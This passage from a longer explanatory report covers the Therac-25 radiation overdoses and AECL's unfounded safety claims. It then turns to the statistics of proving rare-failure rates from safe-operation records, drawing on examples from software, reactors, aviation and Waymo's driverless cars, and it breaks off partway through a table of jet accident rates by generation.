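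AECL installed 11 Therac-25 machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. They stopped often, usually displaying the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. After a minor stop, the operator could press the P key to proceed, up to five times. In *Medical Devices*, a later account of the accidents, Leveson reports that one clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator testified that she had learned in training there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

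### The first three overdoses

On 3 June 1985 a woman receiving follow-up treatment for breast cancer in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. Nobody knows what the console displayed, because the printout of treatment data was switched off and nobody investigated carefully. The clinic's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and the company's engineers said it could not.

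Later, Still estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a typical treatment was about 200. (A rad is a hundredth of a gray.) Her doctors first thought the reddening was a normal reaction or a sign of her disease, and sent her back for more treatment on the same machine. She eventually lost her breast and the use of her arm. AECL changed nothing, even after she sued in November.

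On 26 July, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and the display read "no dose". The operator pressed P and got the same result, and after five attempts the machine shut down fully. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. The patient whose treatment was interrupted had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer in November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement.

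AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position, so it redesigned the system to tolerate a faulty switch and added a software check. It told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000), but admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. While AECL worked on the repair, it told four American clinics to check the turntable by eye, without mentioning that a patient had been hurt.

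A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor, independent of the computer, to confirm the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator also asked for one, and wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end a treatment instead of pausing it. AECL did not install the sensor at the time, and only cut the number of retries allowed after a pause from five to three. After the modifications, it told clinics they could return to normal operation.

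In December 1985 a woman treated on a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening on her hip. The staff suspected her heating pad and X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. They wrote to AECL, which replied that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the damage, and that there had "apparently been no other instances". By then AECL knew about the injury in Hamilton and probably about the lawsuit in Georgia. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown and kept using the machine.

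### Tyler and the fast edit

The East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before 21 March 1986. That day the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, returned quickly to the bottom of the screen and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The display showed 6 units of radiation delivered out of the 202 she had requested, so she pressed P to proceed.

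The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when she pressed the key to resume treatment. Based on later simulations, his estimated dose was 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months later.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, said they told him they knew of no other overexposures. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none. Hager checked the calibration, and the centre resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator corrected the same slip while setting up treatment for a man with skin cancer on his face, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. The patient died three weeks later with radiation damage to his brain.

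This time Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the malfunction appeared only when she edited the prescription quickly. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained this.

After the operator entered a prescription, the program took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steered the beam. For most of that time it did not check for changes. If she finished changing the prescription from X-rays to electrons within the eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam at its X-ray settings. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the program never checked that the turntable and beam matched. The intense beam overwhelmed the dose detectors, which then registered an underdose.

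On 15 April AECL told clinics to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and disable the switch beneath it with tape. The FDA objected that AECL had described neither the defect nor the danger, and declared the machine defective on 2 May. Clinics kept using the Therac-25 while AECL worked on a permanent repair.

### The second Yakima overdose and the counter

On 17 January 1987 a man in Yakima was due to receive 86 rads. The operator moved the turntable to the mirror position to check the alignment, then gave the "set" command to return it for treatment. The console displayed "beam ready". When the operator turned on the beam, the console showed no dose and the machine paused, so the operator pressed P. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads, and died in April.

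AECL spent a week checking the hardware before it found a second software fault. During set-up, the program ran the same test several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. If the counter was above zero, the program checked the turntable's position. But the counter occupied one byte, which holds only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had given the "set" command when the counter was at zero.

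If the timing was random, roughly one command in 256 would coincide with a skipped check. A tester who tried the command 50 times with the turntable in the wrong position would have about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. AECL corrected the fault by setting the counter to a fixed value above zero on every pass.

### The same fault on an older machine

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether the Therac-20 had the same fault. Whenever new students used his centre's Therac-20, it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers as often as three times a week, and then it would run for months without trouble. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the fault that had killed the patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20, separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so the only damage was a blown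 fuse.

The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence that its software and protective circuits were safe together. AECL reused some of the software without all of the circuits, so the record gave little assurance about the new machine. The FDA also relied on resemblance to older products when it let AECL sell the Therac-25 through premarket notification, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market.

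### Probabilities without evidence

In March 1983 AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety with a fault tree, as nuclear engineers did for reactors. AECL assumed that testing had already reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. The only computer failures in the tree were apparently hardware faults and random disturbances. AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and of it selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number.

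Testing could not have produced figures like odds of one in 100 billion. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even without a failure, 2,700 hours would be far too short to support such odds.

AECL's claim that it had improved safety by five orders of magnitude was no better founded. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have multiplied the other probabilities in its analysis by the chance of a switch failing, typically about 10⁻⁵. If an overdose now required one more independent failure of that kind, the calculated risk would fall by a factor of 100,000. But AECL had never shown that a switch caused the Hamilton accident, and fixing the switch would not make patients safer if something else had caused the overdose. Yakima's physicist later wrote that the staff had dismissed the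 idea of a malfunction because of AECL's claim.

After the accidents, AECL did a new analysis that included software. It assumed a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for every type of software failure, based on the machine's history. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car. Still, the new figure was much closer to experience. If the 11 machines each ran for 2,000 hours a year, it would imply about two such failures a year across the fleet, while six overdoses actually occurred in about 19 months.

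### How users and regulators forced a repair

Clinics formed a user group in 1986 and complained that AECL had told them too little. AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours. When the Vancouver clinic added its own interlock, AECL called it redundant. In July the FDA asked for a detailed plan for testing the software. AECL replied in September that "no single test plan and report exists", but claimed that its proposed changes would improve safety "by many orders of magnitude".

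Those changes were still not in place when the second Yakima patient was injured. The FDA then concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe, and one of its directors wrote that his staff could not find every way the software might fail. In February 1987 American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment, though the FDA still allowed them to treat patients whose need outweighed the risk. In March the company, users and regulators met and agreed on a course of action within a day.

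The repairs included an independent turntable sensor, like the one the consultant had recommended after the Hamilton accident, and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Later an outside inspector examined the code that spread the beam and selected its energy. He found no errors, but the code was too complex for him to be confident in it, so AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions.

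Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that nobody could be certain that every software problem was gone, but that he was confident the new safeguards would prevent catastrophic consequences. A claim about the safeguards is easier to support than a claim that the software has no faults, because engineers can test whether a circuit stops an excessive pulse without knowing which programming error might cause one.

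### Software standards and safety cases for infusion pumps

Until 1990, American law required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report injuries from medical devices. Congress extended the duty to hospitals that year. In 1996, the FDA issued rules requiring manufacturers to control how they designed devices and to validate their software. That same year, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, published a standard for programmable medical equipment.

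The International Electrotechnical Commission's 2006 standard for medical software, IEC 62304, sorted software into three classes by the worst injury a failure could cause and required more rigorous work for the higher classes. When choosing the class, manufacturers had to assume a 100% probability that the software would fail. Under that rule, AECL, the maker of the Therac-25, could not have used a failure probability like 10⁻¹¹ to argue that its software needed little scrutiny. Manufacturers could choose a lower class if a hardware safeguard reduced the risk.

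The FDA turned to safety cases because of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids to patients. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, including more than 500 deaths. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls over the same period, and in 14 of them there was a reasonable probability that the pump would cause serious harm or death. The FDA listed software defects among the most common problems.

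In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the FDA recommended that manufacturers submit a safety case with each application to sell a new or modified pump. In it, a manufacturer might claim that its pump will not deliver too much of a drug. A nurse could cause an overdose by striking a key twice and entering 55 instead of 5. The manufacturer could set an upper limit for each drug, test whether the pump rejects 55, and explain why the test is adequate.

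The FDA also recommends a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete, and it checks safety cases against reports from pumps already in use. Its examples of hazards include users who ignore warnings that appear too often, much as Therac-25 operators had learned to press P. The guidance isn't binding, so manufacturers can meet the legal requirements in another way.

The pump guidance was still in force in September 2026. The FDA's general guidance on device software, issued in 2023, recommends more documentation for riskier devices, and most infusion pumps belong in the higher of its two levels. For devices that use AI, manufacturers can submit a plan for how they may change the software and how they will test each change. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can release updates that follow it without a new application. In 1986 the FDA had to press AECL to repeat rigorous testing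 after every software change. With these plans, the FDA authorises the test method in advance but does not review the results for each update before it reaches patients.

### Evidence on whether the standards reduced harm

Most of the available evidence concerns regulatory work rather than patients. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* describes a pilot of safety cases in 30 pump applications submitted between 2010 and 2012. Manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but more pumps gained clearance and fewer companies withdrew their applications. Review times did not change significantly. The FDA also inspected all 20 registered pump manufacturers and found that their results improved overall. None of these findings shows that fewer patients received the wrong dose.

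Serious radiotherapy accidents continued after the Therac-25, and software did not cause all of them. In December 1990 a hospital in Zaragoza, Spain, returned an accelerator to service after a faulty repair and injured at least 27 patients, 11 of whom died. In 1996 staff at a hospital in San José, Costa Rica, miscalculated the dose rate of a new radioactive source. They overdosed 115 patients, at least 13 of whom died from radiation injuries. Better software standards probably would not have prevented either accident.

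Saltzer (1996), in teaching notes that he later updated, describes a 2001 case in Panama in which software contributed to overdoses in 28 patients, five of whom died. Staff had found a way to enter several shielding blocks as if they were one. The treatment-planning program accepted the data but calculated treatment times that were much too long. Its designers had not made it reject data in that form, so checking the code against its specification might not have revealed the danger.

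Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that nearly all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, while most standards concentrate on whether programmers implemented the requirements correctly. She also considers the FDA's regulation of medical software weak, with more emphasis on reporting accidents than on preventing them. The Therac-25 fits her argument about requirements less well, because both faults that investigators identified were coding errors. But a requirement for an independent check of the turntable would have guarded against both.

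### What accident reports can show

A single well-documented accident can disprove a claim that something is impossible. AECL repeatedly told hospitals that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and Hager refuted this by reproducing the malfunction. His work also showed the sequence of events that led to it, which a count of injured patients could not have done.

Accident reports are poor evidence of how often failures happen. A US government study found that the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving devices in hospitals. If hospitals had reported infusion-pump problems at that rate, the 56,000 reports would represent at least 5.6 million events. But the study predates the reporting duty Congress imposed in 1990, so the true number may be much lower. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA/AAMI call for safety in infusion pumps* (2012) reports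 that many thousands of pumps worked without incident in the same years. Without knowing how many treatments went well, nobody can turn the number of reports into a rate. A rise in reports could also mean that hospitals reported more diligently.

Accidents are also a biased sample of safety work. Leveson writes that in every software accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision-makers that the accident couldn't happen. This is good evidence that such assessments can mislead, but not of how often they do, because her sample excludes systems that never had an accident.

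Finally, investigators can explain only what they are able to examine. The causes of the first three overdoses remain unproven, although an FDA official thought the Hamilton overdose probably had the same cause as the second Yakima overdose. AECL refused to give users its source code, and Leveson and Turner could not obtain details of how it had developed the software. AECL had not properly investigated Still's question after the first overdose, and other clinics did not learn of the Georgia injury until after later accidents.

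## What a record of safe operation can prove

Accident reports leave out the flights, treatments or hours that went well. Once someone has counted these, analysts can set an upper limit on the failure rate even if nothing has gone wrong. That limit is often much higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability p each time someone uses it, regardless of what happened before. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

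(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for records of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed an operation 300 times without a death still cannot exclude, at the 95% level, a death risk of 1 in 100.

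The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last flight. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/24, or 12.5%, and the exact equation gives 11.7%. The record was therefore compatible with losing one Shuttle in every nine flights. It was also compatible with the risk of 1 in 100,000 that managers claimed, but they would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support that claim.

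To show that a reactor's core will melt no more than once in 20,000 years, close to the rate the Reactor Safety Study calculated, operators would need 60,000 reactor-years without a melt. A fleet of 400 reactors would take 150 years to accumulate them. Aviation regulators want some failures to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

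### Where one in a billion comes from

Regulators derived the aviation target from accident statistics and a guess. *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from a group of European regulators called the Joint Aviation Authorities, explains the reasoning. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had occurred about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then "arbitrarily" assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that would prevent a safe landing. Dividing the allowance equally among these failures gives each a limit of one in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failures, each exactly at the limit, the total risk would be ten times what the regulators intended.

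To show that they meet the target, manufacturers multiply the failure rates of independent backups. The guidance warns that the result can be invalid if the backups could fail from a shared cause. It also says that if the failure of a single part could cause a catastrophe, service experience without such a failure "can never be enough" to dismiss the danger.

The current American guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), keeps the numbers that regulators first worked out for Concorde, on the grounds that aircraft designed to meet them have proved acceptably safe. It adds that the numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The numbers are therefore mainly a design rule, which engineers use alongside backups and judgement.

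The European regulators did not apply these calculations to software, because they considered it infeasible to assess how many errors remain after testing. They instead required manufacturers to follow a specified development process, which was stricter for more critical programs.

### Why testing cannot reach the target

Two papers published in 1993 examined whether anyone could show that software met such targets. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait, on average, about 114,000 years to see one failure, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

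Software developers usually repair faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether the trend of improvement could replace some of the testing. They took six experimental programs whose failure rates other researchers had recorded after each repair, and extended the trends to the required level. One program needed 23 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

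Testing improves reliability less and less as it continues, because the most troublesome faults tend to appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

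Aircraft designers protect against broken hardware with backups, and some hoped to do the same for software by having separate teams each write a version of the same program. Suppose three versions run once a second and vote on each result, and each version is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together about once in 100 million hours. If the versions tend to go wrong on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

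John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Another, which Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version suggests that the input is hard and that the next version may fail too.

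An experiment like this can reveal faults that versions share, but it can't rule out shared faults in very reliable versions. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that fail together once in 10 million hours. In 100 years of testing, engineers would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they then assumed the versions fail independently, they might calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

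### An even chance of the same again

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a program that has never failed will continue to work. They assumed that it fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer knows nothing about the rate beforehand. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. An observer must see a billion safe hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

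The rule of three excludes failure rates that would make the existing record unlikely, while Littlewood and Strigini's formula predicts what will happen next. By either method, a clean record supports claims about a future period of roughly its own length, but not about one a million times longer.

Littlewood and Strigini object to claiming that software has met the 10⁻⁹ target when nobody can demonstrate that it has, not to the target itself. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

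### Evidence from outside the record

Engineers almost always know something about a machine before they test it. In Littlewood and Strigini's method, this knowledge can work like extra hours of testing. If an assessor's earlier knowledge is worth b hours, the probability of t more hours without failure becomes:

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

Suppose an assessor's prior knowledge of a program counts for as much as a million hours of failure-free operation, and the program then passes a 1,000-hour test. The assessor now gives it an even chance of running another 1,001,000 hours without failure, only 0.1% longer than before the test. Nearly all the confidence comes from the earlier belief, so the assessor has to be able to defend that belief.

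Mechanical engineers can often load a beam well beyond its working stress and reasonably expect it to survive smaller loads, although the Comet airliner shows that this reasoning can fail. Software has no such margin, because a program can work with one number and fail with the next. A developer's good record helps somewhat. If ten earlier products made by the same method all met their target, and the assessor knows nothing else, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next will too. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it won't, even if the new product is similar to the old ones.

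The choice of starting belief can change the risk estimate even when the assessor claims no prior knowledge. After 24 safe Shuttle flights, one common way of representing ignorance gives a risk of 1 in 26 for the next flight, and another gives 1 in 50. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that analysts should therefore state and use what they know instead of relying on supposedly neutral assumptions or the 95% limit.

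*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the 95% limit can also mislead when analysts combine several risks. Suppose a machine has ten critical parts and has run 3,000 times without any of them failing. The limit for each part is 1 in 1,000, and adding the ten limits gives 1 in 100. But 3,000 runs without a failure support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the whole machine, so adding the separate limits makes the estimate ten times too pessimistic.

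### Conservative claims from partial beliefs

Experts can seldom describe everything they believe about a failure rate, but they may be able to state part of it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how to use such partial beliefs without inventing the rest. Suppose an expert is 99.9% confident that a shutdown system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. The cautious assumption is that if the expert is wrong, the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 0.001 + 0.00001, or roughly 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the expert's 0.1% doubt.

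Testing can reduce this doubt, because a system that always failed would fail the first test. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program contains no faults, and the program handles 1,000 test demands correctly. If it does have a fault, the worst failure rate to assume is about 1 in 1,000, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during testing and a much lower one would do less harm. On this assumption, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 1 in 25,000, which is 25 times lower than an estimate based on the tests alone.

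The improvement depends on having good grounds for the 90%. The developers might prove mathematically that the program matches its specification, but proofs can contain mistakes and the specification can be wrong. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their paper and complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The method can also be too cautious to be useful. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* tries to reduce this problem.

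### "Proven in use" and faster testing

Industrial companies often want to build new safety systems with software that already has a long history of use. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, allows a "proven in use" argument based on the same statistics. At 99% confidence, the factor of 3 becomes 4.6. In the least demanding safety grade, a continuously running function must fail dangerously no more than once in 100,000 hours, so the company needs about 460,000 hours without a failure. For the most demanding grade, it needs at least 460 million.

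These hours count only if the company used the same version of the software, would have noticed every relevant failure, and gave the software much the same mix of inputs as it will receive in its new job. Ten million hours in office equipment are weak evidence of how an operating system will behave in a chemical plant during an emergency. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for the top grade, even though it acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

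Testing is more practical for a system that acts only occasionally. The software that shuts down a reactor may face one real demand a year, but a simulator can present a new emergency every second. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor was expected to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30 million simulated demands, or nearly a year at one per second. The proposed limit for a later British reactor was one failure in a billion demands. Showing that would take 95 years on one simulator, but about a year on 100.

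By then, doubts about the simulator matter more than the number of tests. It may not produce realistic emergencies, or the program that checks the answers may accept a wrong one. Still, cases like this support Ashmore's reply in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He also warns that a company that only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

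Littlewood and Strigini say they never set a single numerical limit on what testing can show, although other writers often attribute one to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. A few lines of shutdown code are much easier to test than an air traffic control network.

### The reactor record

The world's nuclear power stations have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. If there had been no accidents, this record could have ruled out a core-melt rate above about 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year. Designers of new reactors often calculate rates of one in a million or less, which even an accident-free record of this length could not have confirmed.

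The measured accident rate depends on which past accidents analysts count. The intervals below show the true rates that are plausible for each count at the 95% level, if the accidents were independent.

| What analysts count | Number | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a very large release: Chernobyl and Fukushima | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800 |
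| The same, plus Three Mile Island | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| Reactors destroyed in those accidents, with three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| The same, plus partial melts at Fermi (1966) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 1,300 |

Someone estimating how often a country will have to evacuate a region might use the first row. An operator worried about losing a reactor might use the third row, but the interval there is too narrow because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima.

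Analysts also disagree about which designs belong in the count. Chernobyl's reactor could become unstable at low power and lacked a Western-style containment building, and many engineers therefore consider the accident irrelevant to their own plants. Excluding it is reasonable if they also exclude the years of safe operation at reactors of the same type. Excluding an accident on the grounds that engineers have since fixed its cause is harder to justify. Engineers try to fix the cause of every accident, so under that rule the count would always be close to zero. Including every accident has the opposite fault, because it ignores those fixes.

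The draft Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year. If that rate had applied everywhere, about 1.2 melts would have been expected in 20,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more separate accidents would have been about 12%. The record therefore suggests that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors, but doesn't refute it. The study analysed only two American plants, and a record with so few accidents cannot show whether the estimate was right for those two.

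### Learning from near misses

Because serious accidents are rare, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also uses evidence from precursors, which are events that could have led to a serious accident. Its analysts take a real event, mark the equipment that failed as failed in a model of the plant, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage counts as a thousandth of an accident. If analysts found ten such events in 1,000 reactor-years, the events would add about 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year to the estimated accident rate.

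In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the high-pressure water. NRC analysts estimated that the damage and related problems had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage over a year. Because the lining held, an ordinary count of accidents would have recorded another safe year at the plant.

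The calculation uses the same kind of fault trees as any other probabilistic risk assessment, so it can miss the same accident sequences. It also requires someone to recognise a near miss, which NASA's managers failed to do with the damaged O-rings before Challenger.

Operators at other plants also have to hear about an event to learn from it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they realised their mistake in time. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where nobody had told the operators about the earlier event.

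### Driverless cars

Driverless cars accumulate operating experience faster than reactors do, but human drivers already have few fatal crashes per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

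Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could provide useful evidence about them within months. The largest public record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death (95% interval: 39% to 99%). Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90% over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

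This is fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads where it operates. The comparison needs an adjustment because police never hear about perhaps a third of injury crashes, while Waymo must report its own to the federal government. But an 85% reduction is too large for that adjustment to explain.

The same miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles. Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by then. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another vehicle then struck him.

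If analysts count both crashes, the plausible range is 0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If they count neither, because the Waymo cars apparently did not cause them, the upper limit is 2.4. Both ranges include the human rate. By early 2026 Waymo's total was approaching 200 million miles, which would lower the 2.4 limit to about 1.5 if no other deaths had occurred. These figures apply only to Waymo's cars.

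### Assumptions that fail in practice

All these calculations assume that future conditions will resemble past ones. None of the 24 earlier Shuttle launches, for example, was as cold as Challenger's last. Most of Waymo's miles up to 2025 were on city streets in mild climates, and it began carrying the public on motorways only in November 2025. A company that moves into snowy cities or onto faster roads cannot assume that its old crash rate will still apply.

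The calculations also treat each trial as independent. Human drivers make different mistakes, but cars running the same software may all make the same one. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city, which showed that their miles were not entirely separate trials. If one unusual event can affect the whole fleet, adding cars adds miles but not many more tests of that event.

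Changes to the system also weaken the record, even when they are meant to improve safety. In the same month, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The update was necessary, but it meant that the earlier miles had been driven on a different version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. To be confident from the record alone that a repair did no harm, engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time.

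Finally, a record may be clean only because nobody reported the failures. If users report a fraction r of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n uses without a reported failure is about 3/(r × n). For example, 30,000 treatments without a reported overdose would support a limit of 1 in 10,000 if hospitals reported every overdose, but 1 in 100 if they reported only 1% of them.

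## Design stability and the value of past experience

A record of safe operation becomes weaker evidence of safety when engineers change the machine. Yet airlines keep replacing old aircraft types with new ones, and flying has become much safer. John Downer, the sociologist who studied the Aloha accident, attributes this partly to how little each new airliner differs from its predecessors.

### Downer's argument

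In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer argues that tests are limited by what engineers think to test. An engineer who wants a system to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours has to foresee everything that could go wrong about that often. For a target of 100,000 hours, the engineer must also foresee conditions that are ten times rarer. Each such increase makes it more likely that something important will go untested. Boeing, for example, pressurised half of a 737 fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design life, without producing major cracks. Downer points out that this section was new, properly glued and dry, whereas the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and badly glued, and had flown in warm, salty air.

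Adding backups does not solve this, because they can share a cause of failure that nobody has foreseen. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) gives the example of a British Airways 747 that flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean in June 1982 and lost all four engines. The industry had considered losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines after the aircraft had descended out of the ash.

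Airliners are nonetheless extremely reliable. Downer puts the average time between failures of their critical systems at more than a billion hours, and credits this to decades of learning from aircraft in service. Airlines fly many similar aircraft for a long time, so rare faults eventually appear. The industry pays to investigate failures and close calls, and accepts findings of fault. Manufacturers also delay or forgo promising new materials and layouts so that the lessons from one type still apply to the next.

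Without similar designs, there would be too little experience to support the billion-hour figure. The world's airliners make about 35 million flights a year. If each lasts two hours, the whole fleet needs about 14 years to fly a billion hours, and a single type needs much longer. Analysts can combine the hours of different types only if the types resemble each other in the ways that matter.

Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, concludes that the reasons airliners don't crash should make people doubt the claimed reliability of other hazardous technologies, such as reactors. This means that reactor builders cannot claim the same confidence as airliner builders without comparable experience, not that reactors are unsafe.

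### Accident rates by jet generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations. It counts an accident as fatal if it kills or seriously injures someone. The rates below are averages over the last ten years for which Airbus gives a figure.

| Generation | First service | Main new technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
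|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early jets with dials and simple autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | About 2008 |
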